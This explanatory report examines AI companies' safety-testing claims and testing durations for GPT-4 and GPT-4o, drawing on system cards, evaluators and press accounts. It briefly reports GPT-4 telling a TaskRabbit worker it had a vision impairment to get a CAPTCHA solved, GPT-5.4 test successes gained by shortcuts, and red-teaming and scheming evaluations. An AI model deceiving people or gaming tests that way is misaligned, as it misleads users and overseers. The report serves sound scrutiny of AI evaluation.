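# What AI companies say about safety testing at launch, and how long the testing took

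## Launch posts, system cards and the ways to measure testing time

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test new models for harmful behaviour and dangerous abilities before releasing them. They describe this testing in launch posts and system cards. A launch post announces a model to a general audience. Most of it covers what the model can do and who can use it, usually with a sentence or short passage on safety. A system card is a longer technical document that reports the model's safety tests and their results. Between 2023 and 2026, the safety passages in launch posts often used phrases such as "extensive external red teaming" or "our most rigorous safety program to date". Over the same years, journalists, outside testers and at times the companies themselves described testing that lasted a week or a few days. Some of these accounts contradict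 each other, but others only measure different things, and distinguishing the two cases requires some specific terms.

### Who reads what

The company writes both the launch post and the system card. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* lists the public, regulators, developers, researchers and journalists among the readers a system card has to serve. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts 6 pages of assessment in the card for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, from June 2024, and more than 200 in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. That length probably puts many readers off. In *Skip The Hype Reel*, an analyst at the research firm Forrester paused the launch video for OpenAI's GPT-5 and turned to the system card instead, for its "dense, dry text". Most of the public probably sees only the launch post, or a news story that quotes it.

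The meaning of "system card" also varies somewhat between companies. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* gives the example of GPT-5, a product made of a fast model, a slower reasoning model, smaller fallback versions and a router that chose between them. The evaluations in OpenAI's card focused on particular models within that product, so a launch post may refer to testing "GPT-5" when the tests in the card cover only some of its parts. Anthropic uses the term for a document on a model's capabilities, its safety evaluations and the decision to release it.

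### The steps before a release

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The cheapest kind is automated. Staff run the model through a fixed set of questions or tasks, and software scores the answers. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers, gives typical durations. Comparing a new model with older ones on automated tests takes days. Testing a model for a specific skill that would remove an obstacle to serious harm, such as coaching a novice through laboratory work, takes a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the candidate model, and longer if the first results look worrying. In the most realistic method, novices attempt a simulated dangerous task with and without the model's help. These studies cost so much that the Forum suggests running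 them periodically instead of for every release.

The industry itself describes a few days of testing on a nearly finished model as not unusual, so it matters which tests fit into those days. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for rating models on catastrophic risks before release, makes the same division between tests. Every model under the policy goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with preset score levels that suggest a danger threshold may be near. "Deep dives", which can include expert red teaming, laboratory studies and outside evaluators, follow only when the company's reviewers want more evidence. OpenAI gives the faster pace of its releases as a reason for relying on methods that scale.

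Red teaming means having people or programs try to make a model produce harmful output, to find its weaknesses. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, divide it by method (people write the attacks, software generates them, or both) and by who does it (the company's staff or outsiders). Red teaming is especially useful for finding problems that nobody has written a test for yet. Red teamers working on GPT-4o, for instance, found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice, and OpenAI then built safeguards and evaluations for that problem. The term "external red teaming" means that outsiders took part, but it doesn't specify how long they had.

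Evaluations for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, need a further step called elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill, or because it refused, ran out of attempts or had poor tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives two examples of how much this matters. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget in a test of cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers discarded the successes the model had achieved by taking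 shortcuts in the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A hurried test can therefore underestimate a model's ability if testers put too little effort into elicitation, or overestimate it if they don't read the results closely enough. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Outside evaluators are organisations that test a model they did not develop. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), in a second report, lists three uses for them: confirming the developer's findings, checking them by independent methods and supplying missing expertise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, outside evaluators still usually tested checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) through a software interface. It also describes two newer engagements inside AI companies.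 One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident. Neither engagement tested a new model before launch, so neither counts as pre-release testing, although a company could truthfully describe either as outside scrutiny.

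The internal decision comes last. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders reviews the results and recommends what to do. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers sometimes begin a limited release while deeper assessments continue.

### Four measures of testing time

"How long did they test it?" has at least four answers.

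Testing time can be measured in at least four ways. The first is the calendar time from the final checkpoint to release, which is the longest anyone can have tested the exact model the public received before it launched. The second is the access window, the calendar time between a tester's first access to a model and the model's release, which may differ between testers. The third is working time, the number of person-hours spent on testing. The fourth and broadest measure covers all testing during development, starting with the earliest checkpoint that anyone examined.

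Different ways of measuring testing time can give very different results. Suppose a company releases a model called Heron on 2 July. Its safety staff ran their first automated evaluations on an early checkpoint on 2 February and repeated them during training. On 11 June, two people at an outside evaluator received a later checkpoint, and each worked on it for two eight-hour days a week until the launch. Training ended on the morning of 28 June. Six employees then repeated the main tests on the finished model, working ten hours a day for four days.

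| Measure | Heron |
|---|---|
| All testing during development | 2 February to 2 July: five months |
| Outside evaluator's access window | 11 June to 2 July: three weeks |
| Final checkpoint to release | 28 June to 2 July: four days |
| Working time | 96 person-hours for the outside evaluator; 240 for the employees in the last four days |

The launch post mentions "five months of safety testing". The company reports in the system card that an outside evaluator had three weeks of access. An employee tells a newspaper that the company tested the model for four days. All three statements are true. However, the outside evaluator never had access to the version released to the public, and the four days of testing involved two and a half times as many person-hours as the evaluator's three weeks. Person-hours don't include tests that ran overnight unattended.

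Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) compare access windows in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. With three weeks or less, they argue, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses but usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that failed. They assume that staffing stays constant, so that a longer window means more expert hours. A longer window may not provide more hours if the evaluators work only part-time. They also acknowledge a problem with starting early. If evaluators start four weeks before launch, the company may go on changing the model, and the version they tested may differ too much from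 the one it releases. To give evaluators a longer window with the final checkpoint, the company would have to finish the model and wait to release it.

### Three questions for every case

The same questions apply to each claim about testing, from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in 2026: how long the testing lasted and by which measure, which risks and which checkpoint it covered, and who did it and on what terms.

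The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected answers from several companies, and its comparison shows why duration alone is limited evidence of how well a model was tested. The longest window that OpenAI gave any outside evaluator before release was between two and three weeks. Google DeepMind's was between three and five weeks, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported more than five. But neither Google DeepMind nor xAI named its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask those evaluators how they used the time.

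Tests also varied in which model versions and risks they covered. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints and later the launch candidates. The UK institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs of misalignment, such as acting to preserve itself, but this testing could not show whether the model would help a terrorist.

The terms for outside evaluators cover depth of access, payment and control over publication. Most evaluators have black-box access, so they can send prompts and read answers but cannot inspect the model's internal workings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research finding that such tests miss risks, and notes that there is little agreement on the scope of outside assessments or on how to disclose their results. Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators. METR states in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss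 of control* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations but does receive model access and tokens from companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, evaluators who tested GPT-5 before release needed OpenAI's approval to publish what they had learned under confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI had the final say on what its system card included about their work.

### How far to trust each kind of source

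Anonymous sources can tell the press things that no company would put in a launch post. In April 2025 The Decoder, a technology news site, referred to reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4; the Financial Times had published such a report about the o3 model. An insider may be the only person able to describe a deadline or an argument about it. But insiders may know one team's schedule and not another's, may have a grievance, and seldom specify which of the four measures a figure refers to. Such a figure is good evidence that someone close to the work thought the time was too short, but it needs support from a document or a named tester to serve as a measurement.

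Evaluators' reports are the best source on when their access began, what they could see and what they failed to finish, but a poor guide to everything else the company did. Company review can also affect what the reports include. METR let OpenAI review its report on GPT-5 before publication, and Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had redacted, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. Sato added that no redaction had changed the report's conclusions or tone. Readers have to take that on trust, but the list at least tells them what kinds of material are missing. An evaluator that hopes to test the next model also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, whether or not the company pays it.

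Company documents are indispensable for the names of tests, the scores and the version tested, but their main weakness is that companies choose what to include. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with a published reporting standard and found none that gave full details of elicitation. OpenAI promises in its framework to publish the scope of testing and the reasoning behind a release, but does not mention how long the testing took. A system card without dates is therefore ordinary and is not by itself a sign that testing was rushed. The figures that deserve most confidence are the unflattering ones a company publishes about itself, such as the one-week window for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Charnock and colleagues took from Anthropic's own documentation.

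## GPT-4 in 2023: six months before release

Press reports about hurried safety testing tend to compare it with the testing of GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. Two years later, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarised a Financial Times article about testing that took days, and contrasted this with "the six months afforded for GPT4". OpenAI's launch post had also mentioned six months, but for work that was broader than testing.

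OpenAI wrote in its post on GPT-4 that it had spent "6 months iteratively aligning GPT-4 using lessons from our adversarial testing program" and from ChatGPT. Aligning a model here means training it further so that it behaves as the company wants. OpenAI said this work produced its best results so far in factual accuracy, letting users steer the model and refusing forbidden requests, so the six months improved the product as well as its safety. The post gives no duration for the testing that informed this training. OpenAI also wrote that it had "engaged over 50 experts" from fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security to attack the model, but it didn't mention how long they worked. It admitted that users could still get around the safeguards.

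Later versions of the claim were looser. On a product page, OpenAI wrote that it "spent 6 months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned". OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published three weeks after the launch, gave the period as "more than 6 months". According to Analytics India Magazine, Greg Brockman, the company's president, said OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months. Press comparisons repeat Brockman's version.

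### What filled the time

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the same month. The launch came just over seven months after the start of August, so OpenAI slightly understated the period as six months. It had also run some safety tests on earlier checkpoints.

For most of the work, OpenAI repeated the same cycle. Experts and staff probed a version of the model, and OpenAI turned their findings into automated tests and new training data, then retrained the model. Human raters ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained it to produce the kind they preferred. To train refusals, OpenAI also had another copy of GPT-4 classify each answer by a written rubric, for example as a refusal in the right style, a refusal in the wrong style, a harmful answer or a harmless one. OpenAI rewarded the model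 for refusing requests the company knew to be harmful and for answering those it knew to be safe. By the company's measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Fortune that the company spent the six months before GPT-4's release fine-tuning the model to make it safer and easier to use (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*). The article also quotes Lowe on the use of feedback from ChatGPT's users. ChatGPT only became public in late November 2022, so that feedback could have shaped only the second half of the period.

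The launch version of GPT-4 may also have had only days of testing. OpenAI dates its internal adversarial testing of that version to 10 March 2023, four days before release. It had already tested several similar versions, and the outside experts had worked with early versions and precursors of the launch version. The system card doesn't record when the launch version was ready.

### What the outside experts did and found

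Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, interviewed more than a dozen of the experts for the Financial Times. Each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most earned about $100 an hour. If the range of hours holds for all 50 experts, the group spent 500 to 2,000 hours in total, at most roughly one employee's working year. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who studies how AI could cause unintended wars, spent about 10 hours, mostly with a "non-safety" version, according to Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*.

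Several experts put the same questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. They found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours. Its answers were often too vague to use, impractical or wrong, and long answers contained more errors. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough by itself to obtain such a weapon, but that it could speed up the search for information. Lauren Kahn was not alarmed and regarded the work as an exploratory exercise. Gaulkin adds that nobody had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with other methods. Only after the release did OpenAI run a controlled study, in which some participants had GPT-4 and others only the internet for tasks involved in creating a biological threat. On a 10-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students,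 which roughly fits what the red teamers had reported.

Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, got a more worrying result when he connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The model suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it. Murgia describes the compound as an entirely new nerve agent, whereas OpenAI wrote in the system card that red teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. Both statements may be accurate, because White's model had extra tools and suggesting a compound is much easier than engineering one that works. Murgia doesn't report whether anyone checked White's suggestion. OpenAI discusses such tools in a separate passage of the card, so someone who read only the passage on weapons would be more reassured than White was. In the separate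 passage, OpenAI describes how a red teamer used the tools to find purchasable alternatives to a cancer drug, and warns that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

The experts disagreed about how seriously OpenAI took the exercise. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur, started with a version that would help plan a terrorist attack without objecting. OpenAI later gave him a "Safety" version that behaved almost the same way, and he took his concerns to a member of the company's board. By late 2023 he had changed his mind. In *Nathan Labenz on the final push for AGI, understanding OpenAI’s leadership drama*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, he says that what he saw was "pretty narrow" by OpenAI's design and that the company's real effort was much larger. Lauren Kahn and other security testers found that the model's answers became considerably safer over the months, and many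 red teamers told Murgia that the assessment had been rigorous.

The testing covered other languages less thoroughly than English. Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, found that GPT-4 made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had designed and tested its safeguards mainly in English and from an American point of view, and that most of the red teamers had ties to English-speaking, Western countries.

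In 2025 an unnamed person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. This is plausible because the experts worked in short stretches over several months, OpenAI kept giving them new versions, and results like White's depended on someone thinking of the right tools. But the remark doesn't specify which capabilities these were, who found them or how many hours testers had spent looking. The capabilities may have taken two months to find because they were well hidden, because the right specialist joined late or because a newer version was more capable. This single recollection is reasonable evidence that a test lasting a few days can miss things, but it can't show that two months is enough or that a larger team would have needed as long.

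### The Alignment Research Center's evaluation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and computing power without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate subtasks to copies of itself. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up another language model on a server and hiring people online for small jobs. In one exchange reproduced in OpenAI's system card, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC nonetheless found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating on its own.

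ARC had several early versions of the model but not the one OpenAI released, and it could not fine-tune any of them (train them further for the task). The released version could take in more text at once and in some cases solved problems better, and weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning "before a reliable judgement" of these risks was possible. OpenAI published that statement on the day it released the model, but the launch post doesn't mention ARC.

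The same team later found that OpenAI's post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training, had raised GPT-4's performance on a set of fairly easy agent tasks by 26 percentage points, about the same gain as from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 (METR, 2024). Some of that training may have taken place after the launch, but the result shows that an early version can be a poor guide to the released one.

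ARC's finding was probably right, but OpenAI released GPT-4 before ARC had the access it needed to confirm it. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tested four agents on 12 tasks. Two of the agents used the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March, and another used the pre-release version that red teamers had received. All four completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing test, an agent built on the released model researched a different person with the same name as the target. Kinniment and colleagues cautioned that their results applied only to the agents they had built, and that fine-tuning could produce substantially more capable ones.

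### The test in India

Some members of the public used GPT-4 before OpenAI had finished this work. In 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. According to two accounts, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without the board's approval. One is an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. According to a summary of it in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, OpenAI's chief executive also failed to tell the company's directors about the test. The other is a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the test ran through Bing and OpenAI had advised against it. Both accounts draw on insiders, possibly some of the same ones.

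Microsoft's account of its tests in India changed over time. In February 2023 Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have met Bing's chatbot months before its public launch. Microsoft said then that its tests in India had used "earlier models", according to Semafor. A spokesman, Frank Shaw, later denied that the tests had involved GPT-4, and the company then confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam. That reversal is stronger evidence than either insider account, because Microsoft had every reason to keep to its denial. Microsoft has also written that GPT-4 went through the joint review process, which may well be true of the public launch but doesn't address the complaint about India.

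A larger group got access to GPT-4 in February 2023, when Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited set of users. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building the chatbot on the unreleased model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Within weeks, the chatbot had told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. The six months therefore refer to the time before OpenAI's own release, and some Bing users got access earlier.

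### A standard or a circumstance

No law or published company policy required OpenAI to wait six months. One reason it gave for the wait in the system card had little to do with testing. OpenAI feared "acceleration risk", its term for the danger that releasing GPT-4 would push competitors to hurry and lower their safety standards. It hired forecasters with good track records, who predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk. OpenAI released the model anyway, and described its decision as a balance between limiting risk, allowing useful applications and learning from real use. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, told Kahn that the safeguards and the model's improved safety scores made OpenAI feel it was "appropriate to proceed", and did not mention a minimum testing period.

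OpenAI came closest to setting a standard in April 2023, when it wrote that taking longer than six months with future systems "may sometimes be necessary". It also wrote that governments and AI companies had to ensure that "no one cuts corners to get ahead". OpenAI was treating six months as a precedent, but it made no commitment.

OpenAI probably waited six months mostly because it needed that time to turn a raw model into a product it was willing to sell. The outside experts worked part-time alongside that effort. Later models could reuse refusal training and automated tests that OpenAI had to develop for GPT-4, so a shorter wait doesn't prove that the company took less care. It is fairer to compare how long testers had access to each model. Even an expert who worked only 10 hours on GPT-4 could spread them over months, think about the results and come back to try a newer version, which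 a tester with a few days cannot do.

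## GPT-4o in 2024: extensive red teaming and a one-week evaluation

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4. The "o" stands for "omni", because a single model takes in text, images, audio and video and can reply in text, speech or images. OpenAI offered it to both free and paying ChatGPT users, so any weakness the testers missed would reach a very large number of people.

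In its launch post, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI said the model had "undergone extensive external red teaming with 70+ external experts" in fields such as social psychology, bias and misinformation. OpenAI also said it had assessed GPT-4o under its Preparedness Framework by running automated and human evaluations "throughout the model training process".

In 2024 the framework covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act without human help. OpenAI promised to release only models that rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place. The post includes GPT-4o's scorecard, dated 8 May, five days before the launch. OpenAI rated the model medium for persuasion and low in every other category. It gave no duration for the red teaming or the evaluations. It left the details to a system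 card, which it published on 8 August, almost three months after the launch.

### The Washington Post's account

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the Preparedness evaluations into one week. The article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, cites three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." They said members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol because OpenAI's leaders had already set a launch date in May. Employees complained about the schedule. Before the tests began, the company had invited staff to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices.

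In the same article, a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, said he had realised in April that time would be tight. He was also unnamed. He and company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, agreed that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began "dry runs" so that it could start "the moment we have the model". It scheduled human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the scores would be limited.

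OpenAI replied through this representative and a spokesperson, Lindsey Held. Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested extensively, both internally and externally, in line with its 2023 commitments to the White House, and had held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work. She added that it had committed to allowing more time in future. The representative said one week was enough to complete the tests, but the timing had been "squeezed". He did not think the team had skirted any tests. He also called it "just not the best way to do it", recalled that afterwards "we said, 'Let's not do it again'", and said the team was rethinking its whole approach.

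A representative of the testing team confirmed that the evaluation took a week, and he had no reason to understate the time. Most press figures of this kind depend on people whom the company contradicts. The two sides disagree only about whether a week was enough, and they may have meant different things by "enough". A team can finish a list of tests in less time than it needs to investigate odd results, repeat failed runs and let reviewers question the scores. The representative confirmed that the team finished the tests, but his warning to the Safety Advisory Group suggests that the reviewing got too little time.

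The party is weaker evidence than it first appears, because employees expected the model to pass and the fallback plan meant OpenAI could launch some version of GPT-4o that day, whatever the tests on the newest version showed. The invitations do support the claim that leaders treated the date as fixed. The fallback plan could only protect the public from problems the team noticed within the week.

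The Post also quotes two former employees, but it is easy to read too much into their remarks. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he had led a different safety team, which worked on the long-term risks of far more advanced systems. William Saunders spoke of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had left in February, before the GPT-4o evaluations, so his remark is evidence of a habit at the company rather than of what happened that week.

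### Four phases of red teaming

The red teaming was separate from the one-week evaluation, involved different people, and took much longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 external red teamers had backgrounds in a total of 29 countries and 45 languages. They tested successive snapshots of the model in four phases from early March to late June 2024.

| Phase | Red teamers | Version tested | Input and output | Conversations |
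|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints still in development | Audio and text in; audio and text out | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Audio, images and text in; audio and text out | Single and longer exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and release candidates with improved safeguards | Audio, images and text in; audio, images and text out | Longer exchanges |
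| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, used through the iPhone app | Audio and video in; audio out | Longer exchanges in real time |

The phases had 170 places in total, so some people probably took part more than once. OpenAI did not date each phase, but the programme covered about ten weeks before the launch and six after it. The first two phases had only 40 places, so if the "70+" experts in the launch post all belonged to this programme, the third phase must have begun by 13 May. The fourth may have taken place entirely after the launch.

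Continuing to red team GPT-4o after its launch was mostly consistent with what OpenAI had promised, because the company released only part of the model on 13 May. Users could type or upload images, and GPT-4o answered in text. Speech was to follow over the coming weeks and months, and in August OpenAI still described its new voice mode as a limited alpha, an early trial with few users. The fourth phase of red teaming tested that voice mode. OpenAI also announced in the launch post that "extended red team access" would start that day. Held's reply about holding back features was accurate, and the delay gave testers time with the newest and least understood feature.

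The red teamers concentrated on speech, which the public did not yet have. OpenAI asked them to look for new risks and to stress-test safeguards, "specifically those introduced by audio input and generation". The launch post similarly describes the red teaming as a way to find risks that the "newly added modalities" create or amplify. Someone who reads only the phrase "extensive external red teaming" will probably assume that it mainly covered the product on sale that day. For text and images, OpenAI relied on its earlier work. It wrote in a footnote to the card that it had evaluated these too and had found no risks beyond those already described for GPT-4 and its image-reading version.

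Testing over several months let OpenAI act on the red teamers' findings. In a separate safety update, OpenAI said it had turned weaknesses in earlier checkpoints into evaluations for later ones. According to the card, an early version of GPT-4o refused to identify a speaker by voice in 83% of the cases where it should have, and the deployed version did so in 98%. Correct responses to questions about sensitive traits, such as a speaker's accent, rose from 60% to 84%. Red teamers could still get the model to read out false information and produce conspiracy theories, and they worried that these would be more convincing in an emotional voice. OpenAI listed this among the risks for which its safeguards were not yet mature.

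The word "extensive" is fair by headcount and calendar time, but it is harder to judge than the dates. OpenAI published the number of red teamers, their languages and their fields, but not their hours. The experts who tested GPT-4 had each spent between 10 and 40 hours on it. Without a comparable figure for GPT-4o, it is unclear whether the larger group did more work.

The Post's report and the red-teaming claim are compatible because they describe different tests. The report concerns a week of structured tests for catastrophic risks on a nearly finished model, while the claim concerns months of exploratory attacks by outsiders, mostly on speech. The two are easy to confuse because OpenAI described them in adjacent paragraphs of the launch post, and Held's phrase about extensive internal and external tests covered both. The red teaming lasted ten weeks and the Preparedness evaluations one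 week, but neither figure shows whether the other kind of testing was long enough.

### What "throughout" covered

OpenAI's second claim and the Post's report are about the same evaluations, so they could conflict. In the card, OpenAI repeated that it had evaluated the model throughout training and development, and added "including a final sweep before model launch". The final sweep probably took place during the week that the Post described. If so, OpenAI ran some tests on earlier versions over a longer period, then ran the full set on the launch version in a week.

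The fallback plan supports this reading, because OpenAI could fall back on an earlier version only if its staff had already tested one. It also explains why the Post reported that invitations went out before testing "on the model" had begun, since that phrase presumably refers to the launch version. The representative had reason to describe the planning favourably, but he volunteered the plan along with several admissions that embarrassed the company.

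One of the tests in the card also took too long to fit into the week. OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o's speech was by having people listen to audio clips or talk with the model, measuring how far their political opinions moved, and surveying them again a week later. More than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race took part. The clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips made by humans, and conversations with the model shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. Both effects had almost disappeared a week later. OpenAI did not date the study, which may have taken place after the launch because speech came out later. The card therefore covers more than the compressed week, but some of the extra testing may have come afterwards instead of during training.

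The rest of the evaluations varied in how much human labour they needed. For cyberattacks, OpenAI gave the model 172 puzzles from hacking competitions, with 10 attempts at each. It solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. For autonomy, the model had to complete tasks such as setting up another language model on a rented server. It failed in all 100 trials, although it managed some of the steps. Software can run and score most tests like these overnight, on one checkpoint after another. The biology test took more human labour, because a study of its kind needs recruits, appointments and graders. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse, to answer questions about creating a biological threat.

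OpenAI said in its launch post that it ran both "automated and human" evaluations throughout training. The automated evaluations are easy to believe, but the claim about human ones is more doubtful, because the preparedness team had scheduled its evaluators in different cities to start once the model arrived, which suggests that much of the human testing came at the end. OpenAI has not published a list of which checkpoints went through which tests, so nobody outside the company can check. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, complained more broadly to the Post that outsiders have no real assurance that companies follow their own policies.

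"Throughout" is probably true in the sense that OpenAI tested more than one version at more than one time, but it wrongly suggests that the effort was spread over a steady series of checks. By the company's own account, it tested the version that mattered most in one burst against a deadline. Earlier tests could not fully replace the later ones, because a model's abilities can change a good deal in the last stages of training, as METR had found with GPT-4.

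No outside evaluator checked the ratings before the launch either. The August card describes "third party assessments" by METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, but both took place after OpenAI had released the text version and had no part in the decision to release it. METR ran GPT-4o on 86 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research, and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo tested the model's ability to reason about itself and about other people's beliefs, and judged it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, by which it means gaming human oversight to reach a goal. Both results agreed with OpenAI's low rating for autonomy. OpenAI had not claimed in the launch post that either group was involved, and its policy called for outside auditors only when it judged the risks high enough.

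### Nine days and a second result on persuasion

The Wall Street Journal returned to the launch on 27 September 2024. The short summary under the Journal's headline in Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* mentions rushed launches and inadequate safety testing across the company. Four days later, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) gave a fuller account in Fortune's *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. They wrote that the Journal had reported parts of the story first and that several sources had independently confirmed it to them. Some of those sources may also have talked to the Journal or the Post, so the three articles may not be three separate confirmations.

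According to one of Fortune's sources, the teams had nine days for the safety assessment and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the launch date. Safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time. She had delayed other launches at their request, but this time she said the date could not change. Google's developer conference was due to open on 14 May, and OpenAI wanted to announce GPT-4o a day earlier. OpenAI denied this account and said that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

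Nine days and "a single week" could describe the same period, perhaps with a weekend or some preparation counted in only one of them. Someone who worked 20 hours a day for nine days would have put in 180 hours, or four and a half ordinary working weeks. Nobody keeps that up, and the source was probably describing the worst days. Even so, the tests took more work than the number of days suggests, which fits the representative's statement that the team completed them. Long hours are still a poor substitute for more days, because testers have to notice when a result looks wrong, and tired people are worse at that.

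Kahn and colleagues also report that the testing "was not entirely concluded or verified" by the launch, and that the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. This is hard to reconcile with the representative's claim that a week was enough to complete the tests. The date on the scorecard may help explain the difference. If the nine days ended on 13 May, they began around 4 May, and OpenAI had its ratings about four days in, leaving the rest of the time for checking. If they ended on 8 May, the team had finished before the scorecard came out. Neither OpenAI nor its anonymous critics has given a start date.

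According to the same source, a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, and told colleagues that the model might deserve a "high" rating. OpenAI's rules barred the release of any model rated high after safeguards. OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in how the later tests were done, and that "medium" had been correct.

The card, published seven weeks before the press reports, puts the model at the opposite end of the medium range, bordering on low. OpenAI compared articles and chatbots by GPT-4o with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it beat them in three of twelve comparisons, which was just enough to raise the rating for text from low to medium. The rating for speech stayed at low. The Safety Advisory Group called the result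 "borderline medium".

If a model barely reaches medium on one test and high on another, the two tests must have measured persuasion quite differently, or one of them went wrong. More careful checking alone would not explain the gap. OpenAI's explanation is therefore plausible, but it is unsupported, since the company did not describe the later tests or the flaw in them, or mention a second result in the card. Beebom, a technology site, reported in its summary of the Journal's article that researchers worked on a "fix" after the release, which is hard to interpret. If they fixed the test, that agrees with OpenAI's explanation, but if they fixed the model, there was something wrong with the model.

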